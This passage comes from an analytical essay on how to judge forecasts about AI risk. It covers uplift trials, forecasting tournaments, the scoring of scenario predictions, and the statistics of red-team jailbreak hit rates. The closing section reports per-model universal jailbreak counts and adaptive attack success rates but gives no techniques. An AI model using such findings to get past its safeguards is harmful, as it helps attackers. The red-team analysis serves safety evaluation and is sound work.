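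These experts are neither optimists nor pessimists about AI and biology, and correcting for only one of the two errors could make their estimates worse. The hypothetical expert above gave a 10% chance that a model would pass the virology test by early 2026, a 1.5% risk if one did and a 0.17% risk if none did. Suppose, for illustration, that the true risk once a model has passed is 0.3%.

| Correction to her estimate | Chance that a model passes | Risk if one passes | Overall risk |
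|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Date only | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Practical effect only | 10% | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Both | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Her original figure is right because her two mistakes cancel out. An investigator who had only the first study would multiply the figure by five, and one who had only the trial would cut it by about 40%. Both changes would make it less accurate. Errors in real estimates may not cancel this neatly, but the example shows why an investigator needs to know which step of the argument contains an error.

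The two studies used different panels, so they show opposite errors among experts in the field, but not necessarily in the same person. Each study also rests mainly on one event that surprised nearly everyone, which is too little to establish a bias.

### From beginners to real attackers

Other objections to the trial concern what the forecasting error means for the risk of an attack. They do not change the error, because the panel was predicting how these beginners would do with these models.

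Many critics think that beginners are the wrong people to study. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained scientists. People with some training can ask a model better questions and notice more of its mistakes, so they may gain from AI earlier than beginners do. A METR researcher who helped run the trial accepts that it tested only one kind of threat. He writes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder because such people are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Until someone runs such a trial, the panel's pessimism about beginners is no reason to lower an estimate of what AI could do for a trained group.

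Even for beginners, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and tested the tasks separately rather than as a whole project. But participants could not ask other people for help, had only eight weeks, and often used the models poorly. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture, an obvious way to show a model a failing experiment. The METR researcher concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

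The models have also improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to see where the DNA task had gone wrong. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

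Much of the failure therefore happened at a stage that requires no manual skill and where the models often gave bad advice. If all 60 people had received good advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who identified the right pieces may also have been better at lab work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and the researchers expect future trials to show more uplift.

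The size of the increase depends on how hard the manual work is. Experts often say that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find difficult to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers very different skills. They think a beginner can learn to handle liquids or keep a sample sterile within weeks, even without supervision, while learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. The trial gives this some support. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, many more than the trial's designers had expected, but fewer than one in five in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus.

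AI made a much bigger difference when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Most of the models came from the same few months as those in the laboratory trial, so newer technology does not explain the difference. The study was smaller, with 57 people, and the ten who answered most of the written questions alternated between working with and without AI.

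The models often did better alone than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners did not use them as effectively as they could have. An expert's forecast of large uplift from AI would have looked right in this test but wrong in Active Site's. Which result matters more for the risk depends on whether attackers mainly lack knowledge or laboratory skill, and neither study measured that.

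The obvious next step is to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. Active Site has said it is committed to this, and the METR researcher proposes a new trial every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. No results from a repeat had appeared by early December 2026. The median forecaster had already predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial, and the middle half of the panel gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. These forecasts are very close to the result the panel had just seen. If better advice removes much of the difficulty with DNA, the panel will have underestimated the AI group's success in 2026, after overestimating it in 2025.

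### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge the effect of AI even on work they do every day. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers, who predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

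So both the forecasters and the programmers themselves thought AI had sped up the work when it had slowed it down. Experience did not correct the mistake because a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. The result matters for catastrophic risk because AI that speeds up AI research is one way disaster could come about. Anyone who estimates that risk from programmers' impressions of their own speed may think disaster is closer than it is. But the trial covered one kind of programming at one time, and the models soon improved.

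METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that with AI the original group now needed 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The programmers' old forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, which had been wrong in early 2025, falls within the later interval for the original group.

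METR does not trust these figures, however, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty hours alone. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI saves the most time. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR concludes that the true saving was probably larger than it measured, though it cannot tell how much larger. A forecaster who predicted a larger saving than METR measured should not be scored lower for that.

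One remedy is to give every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second experiment, because nobody has to give up AI. But with no group working without AI, it can test only forecasts of how much one model improves on another.

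## Scoring past predictions about AI

Trials are expensive, and each one tests only a few forecasts. But for decades people have made predictions about AI that specify a date, and an investigator doesn't need to run an experiment to score the ones whose dates have passed.

The usual measure for forecasts stated as probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

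Suppose four people forecast ten possible AI harms, and three of the ten happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 30% for each harm | 0.21 | 0 |
| Khan | 10% for each harm | 0.25 | −20 points |
| Lopez | 50% for each harm | 0.25 | +20 points |
| Moore | 100% for three harms that do not happen, 0% for the rest | 0.60 | 0 |

Khan's Brier score is (3 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.25. Lopez gets the same score with the opposite error, because squaring removes the minus sign. To tell the optimist from the pessimist, the scorer also needs the signed error, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. The signed error can't replace the Brier score, because Moore's signed error is zero even though he was wrong about six of the ten harms.

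Khan may have been unlucky. If the ten harms were independent and each really had a 10% chance of happening, three or more would still happen 7% of the time.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of scored forecasts about catastrophic risks comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for the lack of agreement among its participants. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

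| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

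If the figures are the chances of progress at least this fast, a forecaster with perfectly judged ranges would give 90% to some results and 10% to others, and would average 50% in the long run. The averages should therefore be compared with 50% rather than 100%, which would require certainty about every test score. On four independent results, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. These four results were not independent, since they all depended on the same advances in language models. The tournament is therefore good evidence that both groups underestimated one burst of progress, but weaker evidence that they consistently underestimate progress.

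The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So a general belief that technology moves slowly cannot explain the errors about AI. But if faster AI progress is dangerous, underestimating AI and overestimating clean technology both make the future look safer than it is.

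Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, and predicting no change works well for both. The same rule would have missed every AI result in the table. It would also assign zero probability to every unprecedented catastrophe, and would keep outscoring more careful forecasters until one happened.

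Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did not beat the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Taking the median reduces noise but does not correct an error that most participants share.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over to long-range risk?

The tournament also provides the main direct test of the transfer assumption. If short-range accuracy is a guide to long-range risk, the most accurate participants should lean towards a particular view of that risk. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

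This test cannot detect an error that all participants share, because a correlation depends on differences between people. If every participant underestimated AI progress by the same amount and carried that error into their estimate of extinction risk, the correlation would still be zero.

The accuracy score also doesn't distinguish overestimates of AI progress from underestimates. Suppose participants who overestimate progress give high estimates of extinction risk, and those who underestimate it give low ones, so that their bias carries over completely to their risk estimates. Both groups get poor accuracy scores, and the accurate participants give risk estimates in the middle, so accuracy doesn't correlate with the risk estimates.

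Luck weakens the result further. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If a quarter of the variation in accuracy over 38 questions came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and a tournament of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The result is evidence against dismissing one side of the debate as bad forecasters, but it is weak evidence on whether a bias on AI questions carries over.

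A better test would compare each person's signed error on the AI questions with their estimate of AI risk. Superforecasters gave the four AI results less than half the probability that experts did, and they also put the risk of extinction from AI much lower. This is only weak evidence of a link between the errors and the risk estimates, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. If so, the bias appears only in forecasts too distant to score, and a record of short-range forecasts would not reveal it. The pattern need not reflect bias, however,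 since someone can consistently believe that AI will be harmless for ten years and dangerous after that.

Epoch AI's later survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, scored 421 people's forecasts for 2025 and gave a similar null result. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher test scores, but a single year was too short to show which group was right.

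Forecasts can be well calibrated across many subjects and still be biased in one of them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

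Researchers may soon be able to measure how quickly forecasting skill declines as questions become less like traditional ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that nobody yet knows how well they do on other kinds. An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions that a human panel would never have time for, including a series chosen to be progressively less like questions about elections. Researchers would still need questions whose answers can be checked, so the series could not extend to catastrophes.

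### Forecasts made since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One panel member, the writer Benjamin Todd, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. The table combines results from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

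| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
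| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, and the time horizon had almost reached the forecast level with more than seven months left.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem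 about the flow of fluids. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

The panel also shows why a correction can go out of date. In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical about AI progress than the experts, and their forecasts turned out less accurate. By the spring of 2026 the superforecasters were giving earlier dates than the experts. Their median date for an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. For artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work), it was 2047, compared with 2050. An investigator who still adjusted superforecasters' dates by more than experts' dates, because of the 2022 results, would now be wrongly applying the larger correction to the less sceptical group.

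### A scenario graded by its authors

A detailed scenario contains many predictions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Two of the scenario's authors scored its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

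They measured how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. In the scenario, for example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. The real rise took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

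Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in. They got the 65% by averaging within categories of prediction before combining the categories. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75% instead. By any of these measures, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, which is a pessimistic error where faster progress means more danger.

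Later the group erred in the other direction and underestimated AI's effect on progress. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their timelines had hardly changed. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

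Everyone who wrote the update now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows its development. Kokotajlo had previously expected it soonest, and he put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. METR's estimate led many other people to reconsider their dates too, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

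METR's figure is an estimate, not an outcome, so nobody can yet score the August model against it. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the model's error would be much smaller if the true rate were near the bottom of that range.

Revisions to a forecast can be evidence of bias before the outcome is known. A forecaster who expects to raise or lower her estimate next year should do so now, so the direction of changes to a well-judged estimate should not be predictable. Between surveys one year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and their date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Repeated moves like these suggest that people react too slowly to evidence, although one piece of startling news can also move everyone's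 estimates at once.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved less regularly. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029, well after the scenario's date. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and began with a reminder that the group had promised to update in both directions.

### Errors about ability and errors about harm

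Most of these forecasts are about what AI can do or how much money it earns. A forecaster can underestimate these and still overestimate harm, or the reverse, just as the biosecurity experts erred in opposite directions about different steps towards an epidemic.

The survey that Epoch AI scored asked about both AI's abilities and their effects. Three quarters of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. On four tests scored in percentages, their median forecasts averaged 62.5%, below the actual average of 69.1%. If worry about AI led people to exaggerate its progress, these forecasts should have been too high. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified, but 13 points too low for a test of computer use and 20 too low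 for Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents had expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores.

The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger its models posed in four areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The mean signed error of about −48 points is consistent with strong optimism, but if the forecasts had been exactly right and the areas independent, all three ratings would still have risen 12% of the time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the 40% forecast for it.

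These ratings reflect the potential for harm, not harm that has occurred. A high rating for biological weapons means OpenAI believes a model could give real help to someone trying to make one. The closest the survey came to measuring public reaction was having respondents forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI notes that some respondents had expected lost jobs and safety fears to make concern surge.

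Fears of misuse have also come too early. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, spam and abuse. It released the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Before the elections of 2024, many commentators expected a flood of deceptive AI images and recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor later examined 78 cases of AI use in those elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Neither case proves that the fear was baseless. Criminals have since used much stronger models to write fraudulent messages, so the fear about GPT-2, which looked like a false alarm in 2019, now looks more like a premature warning.

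Predictions about jobs have a mixed record. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and there have been none. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities and revenue were right about these effects, so raising all their estimates to correct for the underestimates would have made their forecasts of employment and output less accurate.

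Harms that people underestimated are harder to collect because a harm that nobody foresaw leaves no forecast to score. A scorer who starts from published warnings will therefore find mostly false alarms. To find underestimates, the scorer also has to start from harms that occurred and look up what forecasters had said about them beforehand, counting silence as a low probability.

### Which predictions get scored

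In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. These patterns are a reason to distrust the dates, but the failures do not prove that the predictors generally expected AI too soon. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction that had come due was bound to be wrong, even if the predictions as a whole were sensible.

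Suppose 90 people each predict the year in which AI will first shut down a national power grid, and ten people choose each year from 2027 to 2035. If the shutdown happens in 2031, which is the average of their predictions, the group has no bias.

| Scored at the end of | Too early | Correct | Too late | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 2030 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2031 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

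At the end of 2030, a scorer who counts only settled predictions will find 40 predictions of a shutdown that has not happened, and will conclude that the group is alarmist. The people who named a year after 2031 are just as wrong, but nobody can know that until the shutdown happens, and if the predicted event were human extinction, nobody would be left to find out.

Predictions with short deadlines get scored most often. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months. Scorers can check by the end of 2027 whether one has happened, but they would have to wait decades to check a prediction of a takeover in 2060.

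Questions with a distant deadline have the opposite problem, because only a "yes" can settle them early. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 AI achievements a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2040, and 40 do happen, spread evenly over the 15 years from the start of 2026. By the end of 2028, eight have happened and 92 are still open. A scorer who looks only at those eight finds a signed error of −60 points, because each was given a 40% chance and all of them occurred, and wrongly concludes that the forecasters badly underestimate AI.

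Some of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI has this flaw. The tournament asked in which year AI would win gold at the Olympiad, and the question would still have been open in 2025 if AI had not won. Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when a forecast could already be proven too low but could seldom be proven too high. The flaw cannot explain all of the error, since forecasts for tests such as MATH had fixed dates and AI still beat them. But it probably exaggerates the size of the error in such lists.

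Vague predictions may never be settled. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. A rating of "on track" is itself a forecast by the scorer, and a sympathetic scorer will give it more freely. The Forecasting Research Institute makes its question about artificial general intelligence answerable by asking whether most of its panel will one day agree that it exists, but forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinion.

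The predictions people remember are also a selected sample. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included claims that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger suggests that people overestimate AI and Todd's article suggests that they underestimate it, but both can be right about their own samples. The loudest predictions come from company leaders. Todd found that these leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon, and that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

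Successful predictions can become famous in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's 2021 account of the next five years later read like a roughly accurate history. OpenAI hired him a year after he published it. The record is impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers are unlikely to remember the accounts that failed.

The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But it attached no probabilities to them, so its 48% hit rate can't be used to measure calibration or bias. That rate would mean excellent calibration if each prediction had been given a 50% chance, but terrible calibration if each had been given 90%. To find even the direction of any bias, someone would have to sort the misses into developments that came later than predicted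 and those that went further than predicted.

A scorer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the list of forecasts before looking at any outcomes, and by asking for the probability of an event by several dates instead of a single year. In the power-grid example, an unbiased group would have given some chance to a shutdown by 2028 and a larger chance to one by 2030. The scorer could then grade the whole group on each date, including the people who expected the shutdown much later. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

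## What red-team hit rates say about safety claims

Forecasts about AI take months or years to resolve, but anyone with access to a model can immediately test a claim about its safeguards. Anthropic rates the risk that its models help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". This rating depends partly on filters that block dangerous answers, which Anthropic tests by paying outsiders to get past them and through other red-teaming. In red-teaming, people or systems try to make a safeguard fail before a real attacker does. A jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse.

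A red team's hit rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. It can help reveal bias if the developer first predicts how often the safeguard will fail. Suppose a developer expects a filter to fail once in 1,000 attempts, and a red team gets through six times in 2,000. If the developer's estimate were right, the red team would average two successes in 2,000 attempts and would get six or more only 1.7% of the time, so the developer was probably too optimistic about this filter. If nine of the developer's ten predicted failure rates prove too low, the developer is probably biased toward optimism.

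Red-teaming exposes overly optimistic safety claims more easily than overly pessimistic ones, because a successful attack proves that the safeguard can fail, while a lack of successful attacks may only mean that the red team was unskilled or ran out of time.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that it survives *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

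(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten attempts with no hits, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

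If a red team attacks the developer's filter 300 times without success, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, ten times the rate the developer stated. The test is too small to support the claim, since a filter that failed five times as often as stated would still block all 300 attempts 22% of the time. The red team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the bound down to one in 1,000, which would still allow a thousand failures in a million attempts after release.

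The bound is deliberately cautious, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that analysts who combine several such bounds can end up far too pessimistic. Suppose an attacker has five possible routes and a red team tries each 300 times without success. Adding the five 1% bounds gives a total of 5%. But if the true success rates for the five routes added up to just 1%, the red team would have only a 5% chance of failing on all 1,500 attempts. The correct bound on the total is therefore 1%, a fifth of the sum.

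### Attempts that resemble each other, and attackers who learn

The rule of three also assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the attacks the safeguard will face. Suppose 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each reworded 100 times. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the red team has effectively made 30 attempts, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. If the results for versions of one idea have a correlation of 0.5, each set of 100 counts as about two independent attempts under the formula Kohli applied to AI judges, and the bound is roughly 5%.

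FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested four leading models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which used 1,000 candidate jailbreaks assembled at random from known techniques and another 500 assembled by experts. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

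| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

A statistician who saw only the random candidates would put Gemini's hit rate at no more than about 2.8%. Expert guidance raised the rate to 46%. The statistician's calculation was correct, but real attackers do not choose their methods at random.

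For the two models with no hits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the hit rate among random candidates. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, about 300,000 combinations could still be working jailbreaks. Counting ten variations on one technique as roughly one weakness, Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak in either model, if one exists. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says this is "not a certificate of safety".

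A red team can also overlook its own successes. Timm and colleagues used an automated grader to judge whether answers were harmful, and compared it with human experts on 600 of them. The grader missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. With those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The grader may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because the testers found ten in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

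FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers. *A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested both fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests. Three AI models rechecked every apparent success. Fixed attacks almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and at most 6.1% for Fable 5. The successes came within one or two rounds of revision, without a human expert.

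FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for either model. The two studies do not contradict each other, because a jailbreak can work on one request but fail on most others. But it would be too optimistic to conclude from FAR.AI's result that these models hardly ever give harmful answers.

Hit rates can also change when the attacker can continue the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, the security vendor Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. With longer conversations, the hit rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, but it fell for three Amazon models. An investigator therefore can't correct single-message hit rates by multiplying them all by the same factor.

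### Time to the first failure

Red teams that work long enough nearly always succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI experts found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. Testing only whether a universal jailbreak exists would therefore give the same result for all of these systems, but the time experts need to find the first one differs enormously between them.

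| System | Harmful requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, released 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model tested in two areas | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

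The first two rows come from the trends report, which AISI published in December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Xander Davies of AISI gave the next two figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The last comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

These times show that some companies have made biological misuse much harder, and that a safety claim about biological misuse does not carry over to other dangers, even for the same model. Developers also cannot assume that a more capable model is better defended. In a public competition that AISI analysed, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

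A single time to failure is still a rough measure. If experts succeed at a constant average rate and one success takes seven hours, the average time to a success could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Under the same assumption, the times for two equally strong safeguards would differ at least fortyfold by chance about 5% of the time. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate, as long as the developer also counted the hours of teams that never succeeded, because leaving those out would make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

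Time to failure measures the attacker's effort, which is only one part of the risk. Seven hours of expert work might deter a casual user but not a determined group. AISI notes that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a beginner could use it. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a hit rate, an investigator also needs to know how many people will try and what they could do with the answers.

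### Safety claims that others retested

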